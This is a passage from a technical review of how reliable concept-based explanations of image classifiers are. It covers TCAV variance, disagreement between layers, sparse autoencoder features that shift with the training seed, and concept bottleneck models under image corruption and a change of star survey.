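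The supplement treats these figures as upper limits on how much of a model each dataset can explain. That can't be strictly right, because the original final layer has the same form as the new one and matches 100% of the answers. It seems better to read the shortfall as a sign that the probe images leave much of the network's behaviour undetermined. Several explanations can then fit the images equally well, so it is unsurprising that they disagree.

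### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

When an explanation gives "bed" as the reason for "bedroom", a reader will assume that the network detected the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect the concepts from a network's activations. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is higher when images that contain the concept rank above those that don't, and adjusted the scores for differences in how often each concept and scene appears.

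The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts but 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The network scored 43.3% for "bathroom" but less for each of the five main concepts in one explanation of that answer: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The researchers examined ten scenes in this way, and the explanation for each included at least one concept that scored lower than the scene itself.

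An explanation can be correct even if its concepts are hard to learn, although Ramaswamy and colleagues argue otherwise. A network could recognise a bathroom by combining faint signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub without detecting any of them reliably. But we should still be suspicious of a concept that is hard to learn. If the vector for "shower" mostly tracks whatever surrounds showers in the probe dataset, a second dataset with different surroundings will produce a different vector.

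### The same explanation with different readers

Two readers can reach different conclusions about what the model will do from the same explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with a list of concepts. The participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface added up the weights for four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

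| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46 seconds |
| Example images | n/a | 60.0% | 12 seconds |

The researchers chose photographs for which the correct ticks would always lead to the model's answer, so the errors in the first three rows come from differences between what people saw and what the labels recorded. The small advantage over example images could easily be chance, because results varied by more than 20 percentage points between participants and most groups had only 25 people.

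Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Performance alone would better support a lower limit, since participants already missed more concepts with 16 than with 8. Most participants knew little about machine learning, so developers might accept longer lists.

### Different random images

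CAV explanations add further sources of disagreement, which are easier to follow with the formulas. At a chosen layer, the first part of the network turns an input $x$ into activations $g(x)$, and the rest computes a score $h_k$ for class $k$. For a concept $c$, the analyst fits a vector $v_c$ and a constant $b_c$ so that, as far as possible,

$$g(x)\cdot v_c + b_c > 0$$

for examples of the concept but not for the other images. The sensitivity of one output to the concept is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the vector:

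$$S_{c,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_k(g(x)+\epsilon v_c)-h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x))\cdot v_c.$$

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), summarises a whole class $X_k$ by the share of its inputs with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 suggests that the concept makes the network more likely to predict the class, and a score near 0 suggests that it makes the network less likely to do so. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

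The "other images" are usually a random sample, and a new sample gives a new vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) write in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so conclude first that the concept matters and then that it doesn't. They prove that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and their experiments with images, text and tables confirmed this.

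But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, however many random images they used. They attribute this to inputs with almost no sensitivity to the concept, where a tiny change in the vector flips the sign. Suppose that out of 100 zebra photographs, 40 have clearly positive sensitivity to stripes, 20 have clearly negative sensitivity and 40 are close to zero. The score is 0.7 if 30 of the borderline photographs come out positive, but 0.5 if only 10 do. This variation doesn't average out across the borderline photographs, because they all depend on the same vector and tend to flip together.

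Averaging the scores from $s$ separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to $1/s$. For a fixed supply of random images, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many modest runs over one large one. Averaging makes the TCAV score reproducible, but it doesn't make the model any more sensitive to stripes in the 40 borderline zebra photographs, so the best justification for those outputs would leave stripes out.

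### Different layers

An analyst also has to choose a layer. *Explaining Explainability* shows that a concept's vectors in two layers are unlikely to be equivalent. If $f$ is the part of the network between the layers, vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same effect only if

$$f(a+v_1) = f(a)+v_2$$

for every possible set of activations $a$. Most networks contain steps that break this rule. Take the common step $f(a)=\max(0,a)$ and let $v_1 = 1$. If $a$ is 2, the result rises from 2 to 3, but if $a$ is −3, the result stays at 0. No single $v_2$ can equal both 1 and 0. *Explaining Explainability* proves that the equation requires $f$ to be a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with every step of length $v_1$, which would be a strange coincidence in a trained network.

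Neighbouring layers can give opposite results. In a network trained on the synthetic Elements images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The shape vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor detection can't explain the difference. In a network trained on photographs, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at the second-to-last layer tested, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes.

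To find out how common this is, the researchers defined a consistency score. If a fraction $q$ of the layers give a higher TCAV score than random vectors do, the consistency is $|2(q-0.5)|$. It is 1 when all layers agree on the direction and 0 when they split evenly.

| Network | Mean consistency | Layers split evenly | Consistency of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements images | 0.841 | 5.5% of cases | 23% of cases |
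| Photographs | 0.868 | 2.1% of cases | 14% of cases |

A consistency of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers give the opposite result from the rest. Complete disagreement is rare, but an analyst who tests only one layer has a fair chance of getting an answthat testing another layer would reverse. Each sensitivity may still be calculated correctly. The researchers suspect that the layers represent different aspects of a concept, so the mistake may be giving vectors from different layers the same name.

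### Entangled concepts and positions

One vector can also represent several concepts at once. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on stripes and shape. In the version where every colour was equally common for every shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" got high scores across several layers.

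The researchers conclude that the network probably doesn't use "red", because it correctly recognised all the striped triangles in the test set. This shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise them, but red might still raise its confidence without ever changing an answer. TCAV measures changes in the score, which perfect accuracy doesn't rule out.

Even a good vector for "red" may represent more than redness. When each object could have only one colour, the vectors for different colours often pointed partly away from each other. Moving towards "red" then also meant moving away from "blue" and "green". An analyst who reports that an output depended on redness may have detected the absence of blue instead.

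The position of a concept in the example pictures also affects the explanation. If all the striped objects are on the left, the resulting vector represents stripes on the left. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", such vectors got high TCAV scores, while vectors for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether stripes matter if their examples had stripes in different places.

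For networks whose activations form a grid over the image, an analyst can check for this by rearranging the vector into the same grid and calculating its length at each position:

$$M_{i,j} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d v_{i,j,d}^2},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position and $d$ runs over the activations there. If $M$ is close to zero on the right-hand side, nothing on that side contributes to the sensitivity.

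### When agreement misleads: skin lesions

*Explaining Explainability* applied these checks to a case modelled on an earlier skin-cancer study. The researchers trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. They also tested three features that should be irrelevant: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

With random images for comparison, the clinical vectors were 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead compared each concept with images that experts had labelled as lacking it, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, now often resembled each other more than they resembled anything else. This is probably because both had the same comparison images, so each vector mostly represented the difference from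 those images.

For many clinical concepts, the TCAV scores nevertheless agreed across layers and between the two sets of comparison images. They also made medical sense, since irregular features counted as evidence of cancer, so the scores alone would have reassured an analyst. But the researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support a meaningful conclusion, because one set hardly detected the concepts and the other seemed to represent something else.

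The irrelevant features gave the opposite pattern. Their vectors detected these features with 80–90% accuracy, but the ruler counted towards cancer at one layer and against it at a later one. The ruler's vectors at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust either layer more.

### Different training seeds

Explanations based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can differ because training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed on the same activations from GPT-2, a small 2019 language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

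About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable group only to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable with ten times as much data as in the main experiment. The shares depend on the cut-offs and the type of SAE, but SAEs trained on other language models also had both stable and unstable features.

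The unstable features tended to be rare and superficial. They were active on 0.18% of tokens (the words and word pieces the model processes), compared with 0.44% for stable features. Of their automatically written descriptions, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features were more often about phrases, sentence structure or groups of related meanings. Removing unstable features did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

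Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of the activations, so these features aren't just noise. An invented example shows how this can happen. One SAE has three features at right angles to each other, which an analyst names "stove", "worktop" and "extractor hood". All three have the value 1 for a certain photograph. A second SAE has a single feature that points midway between the three, which the analyst names "cooking area". Its value for the same photograph is $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). Both SAEs rebuild the photograph's activations exactly, but the new direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the old ones, so none of the features counts as recurring.

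Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They generated activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, compared with almost every time for the other 80. This shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to make them unstable, though not that it causes every unstable feature in a real model.

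A plausible name doesn't help to tell stable features from unstable ones. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, hardly any features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Matching directions with different effects

Even when a feature does recur, it may not play the same part in the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired the features of two SAEs by direction, removed one feature from the network's activations and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with its partner. If the first removal changes the output by $\delta$ and the second by $\delta'$, the error is

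$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A partner with exactly half the effect of the original would just pass.

Only 12% of pairs passed at DINOv2's layer 6. At layer 11, 41% passed for SigLIP and 70% for DINOv2, where the SAEs had half as many features. Doubling 0.25 to 0.5 raised the share at DINOv2's layer 6 only to 16%, so the choice of 0.25 doesn't explain the low figure there. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners at random.

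Many partners fail simply because their directions aren't very close. But a close direction isn't enough, because two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. At the layer where Li removed the features, the error works out as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two features' activity matches across the image (1 is a perfect match), and $r$ is the ratio of the overall strength of that activity. If the directions are identical and the features are equally strong, but $\rho$ is 0.7, the error is $1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.6$, far above the limit.

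Using this formula at the edited layer, Li correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. One exception persisted on images that were not used to select it, with an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output. The later layers must have amplified a difference that seemed unimportant at the edited layer.

Li also wanted to know whether features with matching effects keep the same name, but more than nine in ten features didn't fit any of the available object labels. So we can't yet tell how often a new seed would change the words in an image explanation.

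### When is disagreement an error?

Two explanations contradict each other only if they answer the same question. *GRANITE* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a function that hides nothing:

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4.$$

Methods can assign different credits to the same inputs without any of them miscalculating. Suppose all four inputs are 1, so that $f$ is 6. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0 removes 3 points. One method might credit each of them with 3, although the credits for all four inputs then add up to 9. Another might split the shared 3 points evenly, and a third might credit only the pair. The credit for $x_4$ can also differ. It contributes 2 points by itself, but if $x_3$ always equals $x_4$, learning that $x_4$ is 1 instead of 0 raises the expected value of $f$ by 3.

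*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers methods that give each input feature a weight, cites a comparison in which supposedly interchangeable methods had a median rank correlation below 0.5. It recommends checking a disagreement in four steps:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare what each method does when it removes a feature, and what it puts in the feature's place.
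3. Estimate how much of the difference comes from approximation, by running each method with a larger budget.
4. Treat what remains as a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference.

The same steps work reasonably well for concepts. If two TCAV runs disagree and differ only in their random images, they measure the same thing and at least one result is off, so the analyst should average more runs. "Tiles" and "stove" in the dim photograph failed the first check, because one explained the total for "kitchen" and the other explained its lead over "bathroom". Vectors from two layers, or from ADE20k and Pascal, also fail it, since they are different features with the same name. A user who sees only the word "ruler" cannot know this, so an explanation that leaves out the layer and the probe dataset is misleading, even though the calculations may be sound.

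Some disagreements remain after all these checks because more than one set of concepts is sufficient for the model's output. For example, Canizales and colleagues found hundreds of minimal sufficient sets for a single photograph of a car, though this assumes their method of erasing concepts works as intended. The number depends on that method. With an older one, the same search found an average of only 92 sets per image.

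If a kitchen has both a stove and a refrigerator, "the stove was enough" is a valid partial explanation of why the model answered "kitchen". "The model would not have answered 'kitchen' without the stove" is a stronger claim, and it is false because the refrigerator would also have been enough. If a justification only lists "stove", the reader has to guess which claim is meant.

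## How much worse do justifications get outside curated test data?

Most of the disagreements in the last section arose from clean inputs. Blur, noise or a dirty lens can also change concept scores, even when the scene stays the same. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how often this happens by running every test image through the same model twice, once clean and once damaged.

### Damaged photographs

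The three kinds of CBM tested were all built on a frozen copy of CLIP. The label-free CBM and the post-hoc CBM have named concepts. The third, DCBM, cuts objects and parts out of training photographs, groups similar cut-outs, and uses one typical cut-out from each group as a concept, so its user sees a small picture instead of a word. The test images were 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 5,794 bird photographs from CUB.

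The ten kinds of damage each had five levels of severity. Motion blur, random noise, JPEG compression and fog came from a standard benchmark. The other six imitated faulty sensors and obstructions, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and a patch over part of the picture. The patch covered 2% of the picture at the mildest level and 30% at the harshest.

The table gives averages over all ten kinds of damage.

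| Dataset and model | Right answers, clean | Right answers, mildest | Right answers, harshest | Top concept changed, mildest | Top concept changed, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 70% | 60% | 27% | 58% | 91% |
| ImageNet, label-free CBM | 75% | 67% | 35% | 55% | 83% |
| ImageNet, post-hoc CBM | 72% | 63% | 32% | 54% | 82% |
| CUB, DCBM | 76% | 57% | 16% | 88% | 100% |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 75% | 58% | 23% | 78% | 94% |
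| CUB, post-hoc CBM | 78% | 68% | 29% | 65% | 89% |

At the harshest level of damage, a clean image and its damaged copy shared fewer than two of their top five concepts on average. Random noise was the worst kind of damage for every model and left 5–9% of the ImageNet answers right. The patch was the mildest kind on ImageNet and left 47–54% right.

The mildest level is more worrying than the harshest, where images are visibly ruined and a user might distrust the explanation anyway. On ImageNet, the mildest level lowered accuracy by 9–10 percentage points but changed the top concept in more than half of the images. The gap was even wider on CIFAR-10, where blanking out about 1% of the pixels lowered accuracy only from about 95% to 93% but changed the top concept in 52% to 78% of images, depending on the model. A developer who monitored only the answers would hardly notice that the explanations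 had changed.

### Does a new top concept mean a new reason?

These figures probably overstate how often the main reason changed. The "top concept" here is the one with the highest score after standardisation, not the one that contributes most to the answer. In the label-free and post-hoc models, only about 1% of the final classifier's weights are nonzero. The top concept may therefore have had no influence on the answer, and replacing it would then leave the real reasons unchanged.

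Long concept lists may also inflate the number of changes. The two models with named concepts had 4,589 of them on ImageNet, probably including near-synonyms, and a switch between near-synonyms would count as a change even though the explanation meant much the same. This is less of a concern for the post-hoc CBM on CUB, which had only the 112 labelled bird attributes. Its top attribute still changed in 65% of images at the mildest level.

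Changes in ranking also don't measure concept accuracy. If a patch hides a bird's beak, the score for "curved beak" should fall. Blur and noise don't alter the bird, so large changes in its scores are suspicious, but you can't tell from the ranking which scores have become wrong. CUB's labels would allow a more direct check. Some of the clearest figures on concept accuracy still come from the coloured shapes of Schmalwasser and colleagues, where it fell to 77% on unfamiliar images but no right answers were lost.

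### How a cockatoo became an egret

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues followed one photograph through DCBM to see how slight damage could have such a large effect. The model correctly classifies the clean photograph as a sulphur-crested cockatoo. With about 7% of the pixels blanked out, the bird is still easy to see, but the model classifies it as an "American egret".

DCBM has 2,048 concepts on ImageNet. It converts their raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The raw scores are nearly equal, so each concept receives close to 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, for every image. To make the remaining differences usable, the model standardises them:

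$$\tilde a_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $a_k$ is the softmax score of concept $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation over clean images. The final classifier multiplies $\tilde a_k$ by a weight.

For the clean cockatoo image, the top concept had a softmax score of 0.00066. The missing pixels lowered it to 0.00058. The concept's standard deviation was only 0.00003, so this small drop reduced its standardised score from 4.4 to 1.6 and its contribution to "cockatoo" by nearly two thirds.

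An equally tiny increase is enough for another concept to overtake it. If a concept has a mean of 0.00053 and the same standard deviation, a rise in its softmax score from 0.00056 to 0.00061 lifts its standardised score from 1.0 to 2.7, which puts it above the concept that used to rank first. If this concept has a large weight for "egret", the answer can change as well.

When the researchers blurred the same photograph instead, the order of the concepts changed just as visibly, but their contributions still added up to the original answer, "cockatoo". An unchanged answer is therefore no evidence that the reasons for it stayed the same.

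For DCBM's softmax scores, an automatic monitor that watches the scores' overall size (their norm) or how evenly they are spread (their entropy) would not catch this. The scores always add up to 1, so one common norm cannot change. Even at the harshest level, another norm changed by less than 0.1% and the entropy by less than 0.001. Both measures ignore which concept has which score, so if two concepts swapped scores, the norm and entropy would stay the same even though the explanation would give a different reason.

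A monitor would have to check individual concepts or their ranking. But the rankings in this experiment come from comparing each damaged image with its clean copy, which a deployed system doesn't have. The researchers leave the design of a workable monitor to future work.

### How much of the damage comes from the concepts?

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues argue that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores, not in CLIP's embedding of the image. They found that at the harshest level, the clean and damaged embeddings kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, while the concept ranking was almost completely rearranged.

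A similarity of 0.72 may be less reassuring than it sounds. Under the harshest noise on CUB, the similarity was still 0.60, even though DCBM's concept ranking was uncorrelated with its ranking on clean images and the model got only 3% of the answers right. The researchers also trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings, with no concepts in between, which is a better test of where accuracy is lost. The table shows accuracy at the middle severity level.

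| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Points lost | CUB, clean | CUB, damaged | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 79.7% | 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% | 59.1% | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% | 50.8% | 26.9 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% | 39.7% | 35.4 |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% | 35.1% | 40.7 |

On ImageNet, the classifier without concepts lost about as much accuracy as the CBMs, so most of the loss there seems to come from the embedding. On CUB, the concept layer increased the accuracy loss by about 5 points for the post-hoc CBM and 18 for DCBM. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't show how much each stage contributed.

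DCBM's softmax can't be the main cause of the reordering either, because the other two models don't have one and their top concepts changed nearly as often. It probably explains part of the difference between DCBM and the other two.

### Keeping only the stable concepts

Damage doesn't move all concepts equally, so Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tried removing the least stable ones. They measured the stability of concept $k$ by its average shift:

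$$d_k = \frac{1}{50N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\big|r_k(x_{ij}) - r_k(x_i)\big|.$$

Here $r_k$ is the concept's raw score, $x_i$ is one of $N$ clean images, and $x_{i1}$ to $x_{i50}$ are its damaged copies, one for each combination of ten kinds of damage and five severities. For DCBM on ImageNet, most concepts had a shift of around 0.05, but the least stable reached about 0.12. The researchers removed the concepts with the largest shifts and trained a new final classifier on the rest, using clean images. Retraining was necessary because accuracy collapsed when they removed concepts and kept the old weights.

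On ImageNet, accuracy at the middle level of severity rose by only 1.3 points for DCBM, 1.1 for the label-free CBM and 0.7 for the post-hoc CBM, or 3–5% of the accuracy lost to the damage. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point. On CUB, DCBM gained 9.5 points after losing three quarters of its concepts, which recovered almost a quarter of the accuracy lost to the damage. The label-free CBM gained 3.2 points and the post-hoc CBM 1.8, but the post-hoc CBM lost nearly as much (1.6 points) on clean images.

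Random subsets of the same size never beat the full list on damaged images, so the gains come from choosing the right concepts and not just from having fewer. The gains also don't depend on knowing the damage in advance, since all three models still improved on average, though by slightly less, when the researchers tested them on a kind of damage left out of the calculation.

For DCBM, a large shift is partly a sign of a poor cut-out. Its stable concepts tend to be large, sharp pictures of whole objects, while its unstable ones are often tiny slivers. Reducing the resolution of the stable cut-outs more than doubled their median shift, from 0.044 to 0.106. With a list of 200 concepts, just keeping the largest cut-outs gave about half of the advantage over a random choice.

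A small $d_k$ doesn't show that a concept score is correct. A detector that gave every image a score of 0.2 would have a shift of zero and rank as the most stable. Dividing each shift by the score's normal variation, as the researchers did for the post-hoc CBM on CUB, reduces this problem. The reported gains are also only in the number of right answers. Explanations that use the remaining concepts may be no more accurate, and a list that has lost three quarters of its entries is more likely to leave out the real reason.

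### Changing the bird instead of the picture

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that the concept scores of a post-hoc CBM are "comparatively stable", even after changes to as many as ten concepts in an image.

The images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The researchers inserted a concept layer into it, with 15 concepts for birds, so they could flip a concept such as wing colour and have the generator draw the result. They could also add noise to the random numbers, which changes the picture more gradually and flips some concepts too. An ordinary network and a post-hoc CBM built on the same kind of network then classified the pictures before and after each change.

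| Change to the generated bird | Answers changed, ordinary network | Answers changed, CBM | Distance moved by the CBM's concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |
| Strongest noise (flips 4.1 concepts on average) | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |

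The last column is the basis for calling the concepts stable. It gives the straight-line distance between the lists of concept scores before and after the change.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they changed different things and measured the effects differently:

| | Zhang, Prasse and colleagues | Zhang, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying network | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
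| Images | Photographs | Generated pictures |
| Change | Damage to the picture of an unchanged scene | Different concepts in the picture, or noise in the generator |
| Measure for concepts | Whether the ranking stays the same | How far the scores move in total |

Measures of ranking and distance can easily disagree. If two concepts go from 0.30 and 0.29 to 0.29 and 0.30, the scores move by a distance of only 0.014, but the top concept changes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) used a third measure, the overlap between the concepts active in clean and damaged versions of CIFAR-100 photographs. Its model arranges concepts from general to specific, so that "dog" falls within "animal". The overlap stayed above 0.7 at the harshest level of damage, about 0.35 higher than for a label-free CBM. Broad concepts such as "animal" probably survive blur better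 than details do. But the strongest concept can change even when the set of active concepts stays much the same.

### Robust, or failing to notice?

A good detector should change its score for "black tail" a lot when someone edits the image to make a bird's black tail red, but only a little when they blur the image or add noise.

A simple calculation shows how far the scores in the study of generated birds ought to have moved. Suppose each flipped concept changes its own score by the same amount $u$ and leaves the others alone. After $\tau$ flips, the distance is

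$$\sqrt{\tau u^2} = u\sqrt{\tau}.$$

One flip moved the scores by 1.87, so ten flips should move them by $1.87 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 5.9. They actually moved by 4.46, roughly a quarter less. Two flips moved the scores almost exactly as far as expected (2.57 against 2.64), and five moved them somewhat less than expected (3.61 against 4.18). The concept scores therefore responded to the changes, though less fully as the number of flips grew, so they weren't especially stable.

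The noise gives a stronger reason for doubt. The strongest noise flipped only about four of the 15 concepts but moved the scores further than deliberately flipping ten. Noise also alters other things, such as the pose or the background, and the concept scores apparently change with those too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a different cause, the complicated way their generator translates between random numbers, concepts and pictures. The generator could also explain the shortfall after ten flips, if it failed to draw some of the less likely combinations of concepts.

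It is also unclear whether the changed answers were mistakes. A bird with ten of its 15 features reversed may well look like another species, so a classifier that works properly could change 90% of its answers. The ordinary network changed its answers nearly as often as the CBM, and the difference between them remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only for five flips.

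A fair test needs to know what is true after the change. Let $c_k$ say whether concept $k$ is really present, let $\hat c_k$ be the detector's answer, and let $x'$ be the changed version of image $x$. Two probabilities then matter:

$$P\big(\hat c_k(x') = \hat c_k(x) \mid c_k(x') = c_k(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat c_k(x') \ne \hat c_k(x) \mid c_k(x') \ne c_k(x)\big).$$

The first is the chance that the detector's answer stays the same when the concept does, and the second is the chance that it changes when the concept does. Both should be high. A detector that always answers "absent" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A single distance over all the scores can't separate the two because it doesn't show whether the scores that changed belong to the concepts that changed.

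*SUB* (2025) tests for the second kind of failure. Its 38,400 synthetic images show birds with one of their usual attributes replaced by another, across 768 bird-attribute pairs. It found that CBMs' concept predictions had little basis in the attributes themselves and failed on new combinations, even of familiar concepts. General models that handle both images and text had the same problem to a lesser extent.

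We would expect this from a model that recognises the species and fills in its usual features, as Saralajew and colleagues suspect CUB models do. Its concept scores would be very stable. Mild blur wouldn't change them as long as the species was still recognisable, and neither would a new tail. The model would therefore score highly on a test that rewards stability.

### How the task affects robustness

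How often flips change the answer also depends on how similar the possible answers are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated their tests on RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished categories and 18 concepts. Ten flips changed about 6% of the answers, compared with 90% for the birds. Adding five categories that resembled the original ones raised the figure for the ordinary network from 6% to 21%.

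They also used a method called randomised smoothing to calculate how many concepts an opponent could flip with the answer guaranteed to stay the same. The classifier labels 1,000 versions of a picture with randomly flipped concepts, and the most common label becomes the answer. The number of flips it can withstand is calculated from its lead over the other labels. The average reached about 3 concepts for RIVAL-10 but was below 0.01 for birds, so in practice neither the CBM nor the ordinary network could guarantee the same answer for birds after even one flip.

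When the researchers searched for the most harmful changes instead of random ones, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) was more robust than the ordinary network to changes in the generator's random numbers, but less robust to changes in concepts. They use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make models more robust. Robustness depends on what is changed and on whether it is measured by wrong answers or by unstable concepts.

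### A real change of setting: from one star survey to another

All the evidence in this section so far comes from photographs that software has damaged or generated. In practice, a second hospital may have a different scanner, different patients and different labelling habits all at once, and none of the ten kinds of damage imitates that. The studies above therefore don't show how much worse justifications would get for an X-ray grade at another hospital, or for a bird's species in a hiker's snapshot.

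Astronomy offers an example of a real change of setting, though its concepts come from measurements and formulas instead of a learned detector. Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, used data from the Gaia space telescope to train a CBM to sort stars whose brightness varies into six types. The 12 concepts are quantities that astronomers already use, such as a star's colour, the period of its variation and several numbers describing the shape of its brightness curve. On Gaia's stars, the CBM was right 94.4% of the time. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was right 99.8% of the time with the same 12 quantities.

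Yin then applied both models without retraining to 240 stars from OGLE, a ground-based survey. The CBM assigned every star to the same type, so its accuracy fell to 17.5%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. The random forest got 43.8% right.

To find the cause, Yin compared the distribution of each concept in the two surveys, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

$$D = \max_v \big|F_{\text{Gaia}}(v) - F_{\text{OGLE}}(v)\big|,$$

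where $F(v)$ is the share of stars whose value is at most $v$. A $D$ of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. The period transferred well, with a $D$ of 0.07. One of the shape measures had a $D$ of 0.75, an index of variability had 0.89, and the "significance" of the period had 0.99.

In the last of these, one name refers to two different quantities. For Gaia, Yin calculated significance from the period $P$ and its uncertainty $\sigma_P$, as $2\log_{10}(P/\sigma_P)$. For OGLE, it was $-\log_{10}$ of the probability that the periodic signal is a false alarm. A star with a period of 0.5 days, an uncertainty of 0.00005 days and a false-alarm probability of $10^{-20}$ has a significance of 8 by the first formula and 20 by the second. Both numbers are correct, but a model trained on the first kind will treat the second as if it were the first, and an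 explanation that mentions only "period significance" doesn't show which formula was used.

At least one of the comparisons looks unreliable. Gaia's catalogue has no values for one concept, the share of each cycle that a star spends brightening, so Yin entered 0 for every Gaia star. Those zeros should hardly overlap with OGLE's measured values, but the reported $D$ is only 0.40.

This kind of diagnosis, which Yin presents as an advantage of CBMs, isn't much of one here because the random forest has the same 12 inputs and anyone could compare their distributions in the same way. It also didn't lead to a simple repair, since replacing the three worst concepts with values derived from OGLE left accuracy at about 17%. Even after further training on OGLE stars, the CBM reached only 53.3%, compared with 96.3% for the random forest. The CBM's restricted structure makes it easier to inspect but apparently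 also made it harder to adapt.

An artificial test had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with the CBM more robust. When Yin added random noise to all 12 concepts, the CBM's accuracy fell from 94% to 63% and the random forest's from nearly 100% to 31%. This is only one comparison, on 240 stars, but it is a good reason not to assume that robustness to synthetic noise carries over to a real change of setting, such as a new survey.

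Even before the change of survey, correct classifications were also weak evidence of accurate concepts. A second version of the CBM learned to estimate the concepts from the brightness curves, and it classified 92.9% of Gaia's stars correctly. It estimated colour very well, accounting for 97% of the variation between stars. But it accounted for less than half of the variation in most of the numbers describing the curve's shape, and only 4% in one. Yin's comparison with OGLE doesn't show how well these learned estimates would transfer to another survey.

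Differences in quality within a single survey did much less harm. Gaia measures faint stars less precisely, and two of the shape measures varied about three times as much for faint stars as for bright ones. But the first CBM's F1 score, averaged equally over the six types, stayed between 91% and 92% for bright, medium and faint stars. Its training data included stars of all three brightness levels, measured and processed in the same way.

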